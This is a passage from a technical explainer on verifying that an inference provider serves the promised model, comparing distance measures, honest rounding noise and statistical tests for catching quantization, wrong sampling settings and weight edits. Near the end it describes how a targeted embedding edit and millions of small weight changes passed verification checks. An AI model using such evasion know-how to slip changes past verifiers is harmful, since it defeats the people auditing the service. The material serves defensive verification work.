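Multiplying the logits by a constant has the opposite effect, since it changes the probabilities but not the direction of the vector. If a provider multiplies the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 1.1, the cosine distance is 0 and the top token stays the same. The first token's probability rises from 66.5% to 69.3%, the same change as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.91. The KL divergence is about 0.002, well within Modular's suggested maximum.

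To handle both cases, the verifier can subtract the mean from each set of logits and compute the relative ℓ2 error. Adding an offset then gives an error of 0, and multiplying the logits by 1.1 gives an error of 0.1. Pearson correlation would miss the rescaling because it discards each vector's length as well as its mean.

The verifier needs all 128,256 logits to subtract their mean, so this method doesn't work with a provider that returns only the top 20. Log-probabilities are a good substitute, because the conversion from logits removes any shared offset and keeps the effect of rescaling. Even when the verifier has all the logits, subtracting the mean still leaves thousands of very unlikely tokens in the norm. Total variation distance gives those tokens little weight, which makes it a better guide to what a customer would notice.

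### Rescaling activations before comparing them

Activations have no natural scale fixed by probabilities, as logits do. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows how arbitrary the scale can be in recommendation models that predict using the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector. Multiplying one dimension of every user's vector by 10 and dividing the same dimension of every item's vector by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosine similarity between items. For one of the training methods studied, all such rescalings are equally good solutions, and one of them makes the cosine similarity between any two different items zero.

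Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the training method. If training forces every vector to have length 1, the freedom to rescale disappears. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training is too late, because their directions already reflect an arbitrary choice. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes more broadly that researchers should prefer quantities that don't change under rescaling.

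This dispute concerns similarity of meaning. A verifier has an easier task because both sides load the same weights, so their scales can't differ by accident. But because the scales are arbitrary, a tolerance that suits one model may be wrong for another that gives identical outputs. For the same reason, the verifier may rescale each dimension before comparing, as long as it does the same to both vectors.

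The table shows what some common adjustments do to the five-number example:

| Adjustment | Score | Honest run | Edited run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the first entry by 100 | ℓ2 norm | 0.010 | 0.71 |
| Divide the first entry by 100 | Cosine distance | 0.000003 | 0.031 |
| Divide each difference by its honest spread | ℓ2 norm | 1.4 | 143 |
| Subtract 200 from the first entry | Cosine distance | 0.13 | 0.034 |
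| Remove the first entry | ℓ2 norm | 0.002 | 0.71 |
| Cap each difference at 0.1 | ℓ1 norm | 0.102 | 0.200 |

The third row assumes an honest spread of one rounding step for the first four entries and 0.002 for the last. Every adjustment except subtracting 200 gives the edited run the higher score, and dividing by the honest spread makes its score about a hundred times higher.

To measure the spread among honest runs, the verifier has to run the model on every kind of hardware it will accept. The ordinary variation of each dimension across texts is easier to measure and can be used as a substitute. Khatri found that rounding noise tends to be largest in the directions where activations vary most, with a median rank correlation of 0.88. This supports the substitute but doesn't make it exact, because two quantities can have the same order without being proportional.

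Either version needs a minimum spread. If a massive activation never changed during calibration, its measured spread is zero, and the first rounding difference in an honest re-execution would produce an infinite score. One bf16 step at the entry's usual magnitude is a sensible minimum.

Massive activations also distort an average taken over all tokens. Suppose a dimension reaches 2,600 at the first token of a 4,096-token text and stays near 0.5 everywhere else. Its standard deviation is about 41, so dividing by it would make errors at the other 4,095 tokens very hard to detect. The verifier can calibrate the first token separately. In a model that processes text from left to right, that token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so one stored reference works for every prompt that begins with the same token.

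### What centring, removal and clipping cost

Centring works for logits, but here it makes cosine distance misleading. Subtracting a fixed average from both vectors leaves their difference, and therefore any norm of it, unchanged. Cosine distance does change, because without the 200 the vector is only 1.75 long, and one rounding step of 1 changes its direction a lot. The honest run then has a cosine distance of 0.13, about four times that of the edited run.

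Timkey and van Schijndel tested which adjustments brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also varied a lot. Subtracting the mean and then dividing each dimension by its standard deviation gave the most consistent improvement.

Removing the dominant dimensions is simpler, but the verifier then stops checking them. In the example, a provider could replace 200 with 0 and get a perfect score. In a real model, changing an early layer this way would usually affect later activations, so checking a later layer might still catch it. The verifier also has to decide how many directions to remove, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that the results depended heavily on that number.

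The spread of a model's variance across dimensions can indicate whether an alternative to cosine is needed. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 measures on 19 models that turn text into vectors. On the ten models whose variance was well spread over many dimensions, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation with the correct answers. On the nine where a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the gain was 0.055. Removing the dominant directions improved cosine's results and eliminated most of that gain.

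A verifier can easily compute the same share of variance for its own model, but the measures that did best may not suit its task. They did well at recognizing related sentences, where small numerical errors hardly matter. One of them, Canberra distance, divides each difference by the sum of the two absolute values and adds up the results. It gives the honest run a distance of 1.00 and the edited run 0.70, because an entry near zero changes sign in the honest run and contributes 1 by itself. Another measure compares only the order of the entries, which is the same in all three vectors, so it scores both runs as perfect matches.

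Capping each difference keeps the outlier from dominating and needs only one setting. But the cap has to be below the outlier's rounding step. With a cap of 1 or more, the honest run again has the slightly higher ℓ1 score, 1.002 against 1.000. A cap also hides large errors in the outlier. With a cap of 0.1, replacing 200 with 0 adds no more to the score than replacing it with 201. The verifier can catch such errors by checking the outliers separately, with a relative tolerance that allows a few rounding steps but not a missing value.

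## Which deliberate edits stand out from honest noise

An edit can change one number a lot or many numbers a little, and a measure that notices one kind may miss the other. Suppose that in honest runs each of 4,096 activations has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The ℓ2 norm of the errors is then about 64σ, give or take 0.7σ, and the largest error is about 3.8σ, give or take 0.3σ. Now compare an edit that changes a single entry by 10σ with one that adds an independent random change of about 0.5σ to every entry:

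| | ℓ2 norm | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 64.0σ | 3.8σ |
| One entry changed by 10σ | 64.8σ | about 10σ |
| Every entry changed by about 0.5σ | 71.6σ | 4.3σ |

The concentrated edit raises the norm by about one standard deviation of its variation across honest runs, and the spread-out edit raises it by more than ten. If the verifier sets each tolerance to reject 1% of honest runs, checking the norm detects the concentrated edit 11% of the time and the spread-out edit practically always. Checking the largest error detects the concentrated edit practically always and the spread-out edit 10% of the time.

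Statisticians call the two cases sparse and dense. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) recommends sums for dense changes and maxima for sparse ones. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) shows that when the number of entries is large, a sum detects some sparse changes no better than chance, and a maximum does no better on some dense ones. The paper proposes using both. In the example, a verifier could set each tolerance to reject 0.5% of honest runs. It would then reject at most 1% of honest runs in total and still catch both edits nearly every time.

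Some edits are hard to detect with either the norm or the largest error. Changing 30 of the 4,096 entries by 2σ each goes undetected by the norm 84% of the time and by the largest error about 90% of the time. If the same edit recurs at every token, the verifier can add up the squared errors over ten tokens. The edit then raises the total by 4.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 for a single token.

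### When honest noise has heavy tails

These figures assume that honest errors are Gaussian. If they instead follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same σ, large errors are far more common. The largest of 4,096 errors is then typically about 14σ, and 1% of honest runs contain an error above 56σ, so a 10σ change in one entry no longer stands out.

The norm also gets worse, because a single honest error of 56σ adds about 3,100σ² to the squared norm, three times as much as the spread-out edit does. The median absolute error can still detect that edit, which raises it from 0.44σ to about 0.57σ. This increase is more than ten times the median's usual variation between honest runs. *Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025) describes sums and maxima designed for heavy-tailed data, and combines them because the kind of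 change is often unknown in advance.

Token-DiFR's margins have very heavy tails. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, about 1 in 1,000 finite margins exceeded 0.12 and about 1 in 100,000 exceeded 4.28, a threshold 36 times as large. If the errors were Gaussian, the second threshold would be only a third larger than the first.

### Counting changes in quantized weights

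Compressed copies of open models provide real examples of both kinds of edit. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), the verifier repeats the compression from the full-precision weights and compares the result with the published file. The file stores most weights as 4-bit codes, with blocks of weights sharing scales. Two honest copies can differ because compilers round the arithmetic in the search for these scales differently.

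On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, changing one compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights. The median change was 0.014, measured in standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor (a table of weights). Moving a 4-bit code to the next value changes a weight by about 0.27, roughly 20 times as much. Liu and Tsai therefore count the weights that change by more than 0.1.

The number of edits a provider can hide also depends on what the verifier accepts as honest. Across five pairs of build environments, honest differences exceeded 0.1 in 0.018% to 0.19% of weights, so a verifier that accepts all five pairs needs a tolerance of 0.19%. With that tolerance, it caught every test file in which at least 0.2% of the weights had a randomly placed one-step edit. But a provider could make about 2 million such edits among the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights and stay just under it. If the verifier knows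 which pair of environments it is comparing, that number falls to about 200,000.

A few large edits hardly affect the count, so Liu and Tsai also record the largest change. It was at most 2.36 in honest copies and between 2.40 and 2.52 when they moved a single code as far as possible, so one such edit among a billion weights was enough to fail the check. But the gap is narrow, and another honest build environment could easily close it.

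### A wrong temperature and a wrong seed

The same contrast appears in tokens. Karvonen and colleagues changed one sampling setting or one part of the model at a time and recorded several scores. These are for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Provider's set-up | Mean margin | 99.9th percentile of margins | Tokens the verifier's filters exclude | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, four H200s | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.11% | 0.27 |
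| Honest, one A100 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.11% | 0.27 |
| Honest, Hugging Face | 0.06 | 5.24 | 0.24% | 0.27 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.40% | 0.29 |
| Wrong seed | 0.27 | 6.70 | 0.01% | 0.27 |
| Top-p 0.85 instead of 0.95 | 0.02 | 3.13 | 0.00% | 0.23 |
| fp8 key-value cache | 0.02 | 1.80 | 0.40% | 0.28 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 3.07 | 1.14% | 0.30 |

The margin columns leave out the excluded tokens, whose margins are infinite. The first two honest runs and all the edited runs used the serving program vLLM. The third honest run used Hugging Face's inference code.

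A wrong seed gives the highest mean margin in the table because the provider is choosing tokens with different random noise. The cross-entropy stays at 0.27, since the replies are still ordinary samples from the right model. Cross-entropy therefore can't detect this edit even in principle, unless the verifier mistakes a difference between GPUs for a difference between seeds.

At a temperature of 1.1, the provider picks unlikely tokens more often, which raises the cross-entropy. The rise is larger on Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.50 to 0.62. But the margins on Qwen3-30B-A3B are smaller than those of some honest runs, and 99% of the tokens match, compared with 98% for the honest run on four H200s.

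The margins are small because the provider uses the right noise and only scales it slightly too much. Let t* be the provider's token, t̂ the verifier's and g the noise. The provider prefers t* when it multiplies the noise by 1.1, and the verifier prefers t̂ when it multiplies the noise by 1. If their logits agree, the margin can be at most

0.1 × (g[t*] − g[t̂]).

Two noise values usually differ by no more than a few units, so the margin rarely exceeds a few tenths. Rounding in an honest run on an A100 sometimes produces margins more than ten times larger.

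The mean margin therefore gave opposite results for the two edits. For each one, this table lists the ordinary AUC and then the AUC that counts only false positive rates below 1%:

| Tokens | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 / 0.674 | 0.505 / 0.500 |
| 100 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.528 / 0.499 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.624 / 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

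Cross-entropy did detect the wrong temperature at a low false positive rate. The mean margin's failure is specific to Qwen3-30B-A3B and to a baseline that pools honest runs from several GPU set-ups. On Llama 3.1 8B, the mean margin detected the wrong temperature within a few thousand tokens even with a pooled baseline. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it did so when provider and verifier both used one H200 and vLLM. About 99.9% of tokens match between honest runs on that set-up, so there is very little noise to mask the wrong temperature.

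Judging by the last row of the table, the wrong-temperature edit was probably easy to tell from most honest runs, but the noisiest set-up determined the tolerance. The pooled baseline had four honest set-ups. If the wrong-temperature batches scored above three of them and below the single A100, the ordinary AUC would be about 0.75 and the restricted one would stay at chance. The results are close to that.

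The verifier could also have counted the excluded tokens. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the provider's top-p filter presumably lets through some tokens that the verifier's filter removes. In 10,000 tokens, the table implies about 40 excluded tokens at temperature 1.1 and about 11 in the honest vLLM runs. If exclusions are roughly independent, that difference is easy to detect. The count would not reveal a wrong seed or a top-p of 0.85, because neither produces extra exclusions.

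The top-p edit lowers the cross-entropy from 0.27 to 0.23, so a test that flags only high scores would miss it. Karvonen and colleagues flag only scores higher than those in honest runs, to avoid penalizing a provider whose hardware matches the verifier's unusually well. That makes sense for margins, where zero means perfect agreement. For cross-entropy, an unusually low value can also mean that something is wrong, although a misconfigured model can match the honest average.

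### Where to clip the scores

The clipping percentile sets how much one very bad token can add to the mean margin. On Llama 3.1 8B, clipping at the 99.9th percentile of honest margins caps each token at about 0.12, and clipping at the 99.999th percentile caps it at about 4.28.

The lower limit suits quantization, which causes many mismatches throughout the text, while the higher limit suits rare bugs. Karvonen and colleagues simulated one such bug by picking at random among the k most likely tokens at 1% of positions. With k = 2 on Llama, the 99.9th percentile of the margins was 2.45. A limit of 0.12 would cut a margin that large to about a twentieth, so it would count no more than a fairly ordinary honest mismatch.

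On Qwen3-30B-A3B with pooled hardware, the mean margin did worse than cross-entropy with k = 32 and missed the k = 2 bug. Karvonen and colleagues made the k = 2 bug detectable again by clipping the margins at a very high percentile and setting every margin below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging.

The paper's text also gives the 99.99th percentile as the clipping point, which would give every remaining token the same value and make the score a count of extreme tokens. The graph's caption gives the 99.999th percentile, which would let the most extreme tokens count for more.

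Many of the surviving tokens are probably ones that the verifier's filters exclude. In 10,000 tokens, the k = 2 bug affects about 100 positions, picking the most likely token at half of them and the second most likely at the other half. When the most likely token has a probability above 95%, a top-p filter of 0.95 removes the second. The bug run had 31 excluded tokens per 10,000, compared with about 11 in the honest pooled runs. With k = 32, nearly every bad pick falls outside the filters, and the number rises to 94.

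A similar choice arises when the verifier has full probabilities. Guo and colleagues also tried limits above 0.1 on the total variation distance. For LLaMA3-70B, these shares of positions exceeded each limit:

| Limit on the distance | Honest bf16 | fp8 | fp8 share ÷ honest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017% | 1.7% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.0017% | 0.23% | 135 |
| 0.3 | 0.00019% | 0.054% | 280 |

Raising the limit makes each distance above it stronger evidence of fp8, but fewer distances exceed it. A 500-token fp8 reply would contain 8 or 9 positions with distances above 0.1 on average, but only about one reply in four would contain any above 0.3. A high limit is therefore better for pooling many replies than for judging one.

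Guo and colleagues also combine results across requests. In their example, an auditor checks 3,000 requests a day and accepts the provider if no more than three fail. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per request, an honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in ten million. If a provider cheated on 10% of requests and the check caught 1% of those, the provider would fail on about 35% of days and have about a two in a million chance of passing 30 days in a row.

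Since no pooling rule suits every fault, Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several detectors in parallel, each tuned to a different kind of fault. This takes little extra computation once the verifier has the logits. But five detectors that each reject 1% of honest batches can together reject up to 5%, so each needs a lower false positive rate than it would alone.

### When an honest run looks worse than an edited one

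On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the honest Hugging Face run had a mean margin of 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues had copied vLLM's sampling procedure into the Hugging Face set-up, so the difference must come from the forward pass. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, Hugging Face produced no more noise than vLLM. The researchers don't know whether the larger model's mixture-of-experts design or some detail of the software is responsible.

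The verifier could still detect 4-bit weights even with the Hugging Face runs in the honest baseline. One likely reason is that the two means omit excluded tokens, which are almost five times as common with 4-bit weights. If each of those tokens counts as a margin of 5, the mean rises to about 0.11 for 4-bit weights and 0.07 for the Hugging Face run. The fp8 cache was already closer to the honest runs and became difficult to detect with the larger baseline.

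Whether the Hugging Face run should count as honest depends on what the provider promised. The run used the right weights, precision and sampling rule. A verifier that rejects it is in effect requiring vLLM, and a provider that never agreed to use vLLM could fairly object. But a customer who wants the reference model's replies has little reason to treat similar deviations differently because their causes differ. Accepting this run also gives every other provider more room to make deliberate changes without being rejected.

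Karvonen and colleagues left the run out of their main baseline because its margins were comparable to those of an fp8 cache, and they considered margins of that size too large to accept as noise. That rule is hard to apply consistently. They kept the honest run on one A100, although its margins were larger than the fp8 cache's at both the 99th percentile (0.61 compared with 0.52) and the 99.9th (4.02 compared with 1.80).

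They also suggest a simpler method for practical use. The verifier runs a single reference set-up, makes a small deliberate change such as switching to an fp8 cache, and treats the resulting scores as the most noise it will accept. This way, it doesn't have to test every GPU and library that a provider might use. However, a provider that secretly uses an fp8 cache will generally pass, because the method judges honesty by the size of the deviation.

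It may be better for the provider to declare its hardware and software in advance, and for the verifier to keep a separate tolerance for each combination. A noisy library then doesn't loosen the check for providers that don't use it. A dishonest provider would have a reason to declare the noisiest combination on the list, but the verifier may be able to test that claim because, as Cankaya points out, rounding differences act as a fingerprint of the hardware and software that produced them.

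### How small a harmful edit can be

Because two tokens can be almost tied, no distance is small enough to guarantee that the output stays the same. It's more useful to ask how large an edit has to be to change a typical output, and whether honest noise is smaller than that.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* compares the two for its verification system, AFTUNE, using two language models and two image models. It measures both noise and edits as relative ℓ2 errors, and reports how they compare:

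| What the verifier compares | Precision | Honest noise compared with the smallest harmful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | bf16 | similar in size in many configurations |
| Activations | fp32 | orders of magnitude smaller in every configuration |
| Weights after a few training steps | bf16 | orders of magnitude smaller |

For bf16 activations, the smallest edits that changed the model's output often fell within or near the range of honest noise. A tolerance low enough to catch them would also reject many honest runs. Switching to fp32 reduced the noise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which left a clear gap between the noise and those edits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* concludes that activation checks need at least fp32, and that 64-bit precision is unnecessary.

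This overlap is a serious problem for checks on services that run in bf16, and Yao and colleagues' fp32 results don't resolve it. But bf16 activations can still be useful. The edits in this comparison were as small as possible and designed to change one output, whereas a provider that uses 4-bit weights to save money changes the activations at every token, so the verifier can pool evidence across tokens.

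The size of the gap also depends on which layers the verifier checks. Noise builds up when the verifier recomputes many layers in a row, so checking fewer at a time reduces it. Edits near the output can be smaller than edits in early layers because they pass through fewer layers. The last layer is therefore the easiest place to hide a small edit, although it is also where TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR take their fingerprints.

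Even in bf16, planting a hidden trigger or changing the answer to one chosen input required weight changes far larger than the noise from repeating a few training steps. Edits meant to affect many inputs would generally have to be larger still.

The gap is little help in detecting skipped training, though, because a few steps hardly change the weights. A small distance between recorded checkpoints can also be misleading, since forged training records have passed distance checks.

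The gap for weights also doesn't carry over to every comparison. Liu and Tsai changed a quantized model's next token to one they had chosen by editing one row of its token embedding table. No weight moved by more than 0.10 standard deviations, and the edit passed the per-tensor count, the whole-model count and the limit on the largest change. They confirmed the effect on two test inputs, so it isn't clear how reliably such an edit would work on others. Counting all changes in each row might have exposed the edit if it changed much of the row, since honest rebuilding alters few weights.

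Their untargeted edits were less worrying. Multiplying the scales by 1.005 got past all three measures but raised perplexity by only 0.29%. Multiplying them by 1.02 ruined the model, and the verifier detected it easily. A provider could also make about 4.7 million one-step edits without detection by choosing the weights that move least. Together, these edits were a quarter to an eighth the size of the same number of randomly placed edits.

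Liu and Tsai therefore rely on exact rebuilding instead of these statistics. Turning off one compiler optimization gave bit-identical files on both platforms they tested and raised perplexity by 0.06%, which is within measurement error.
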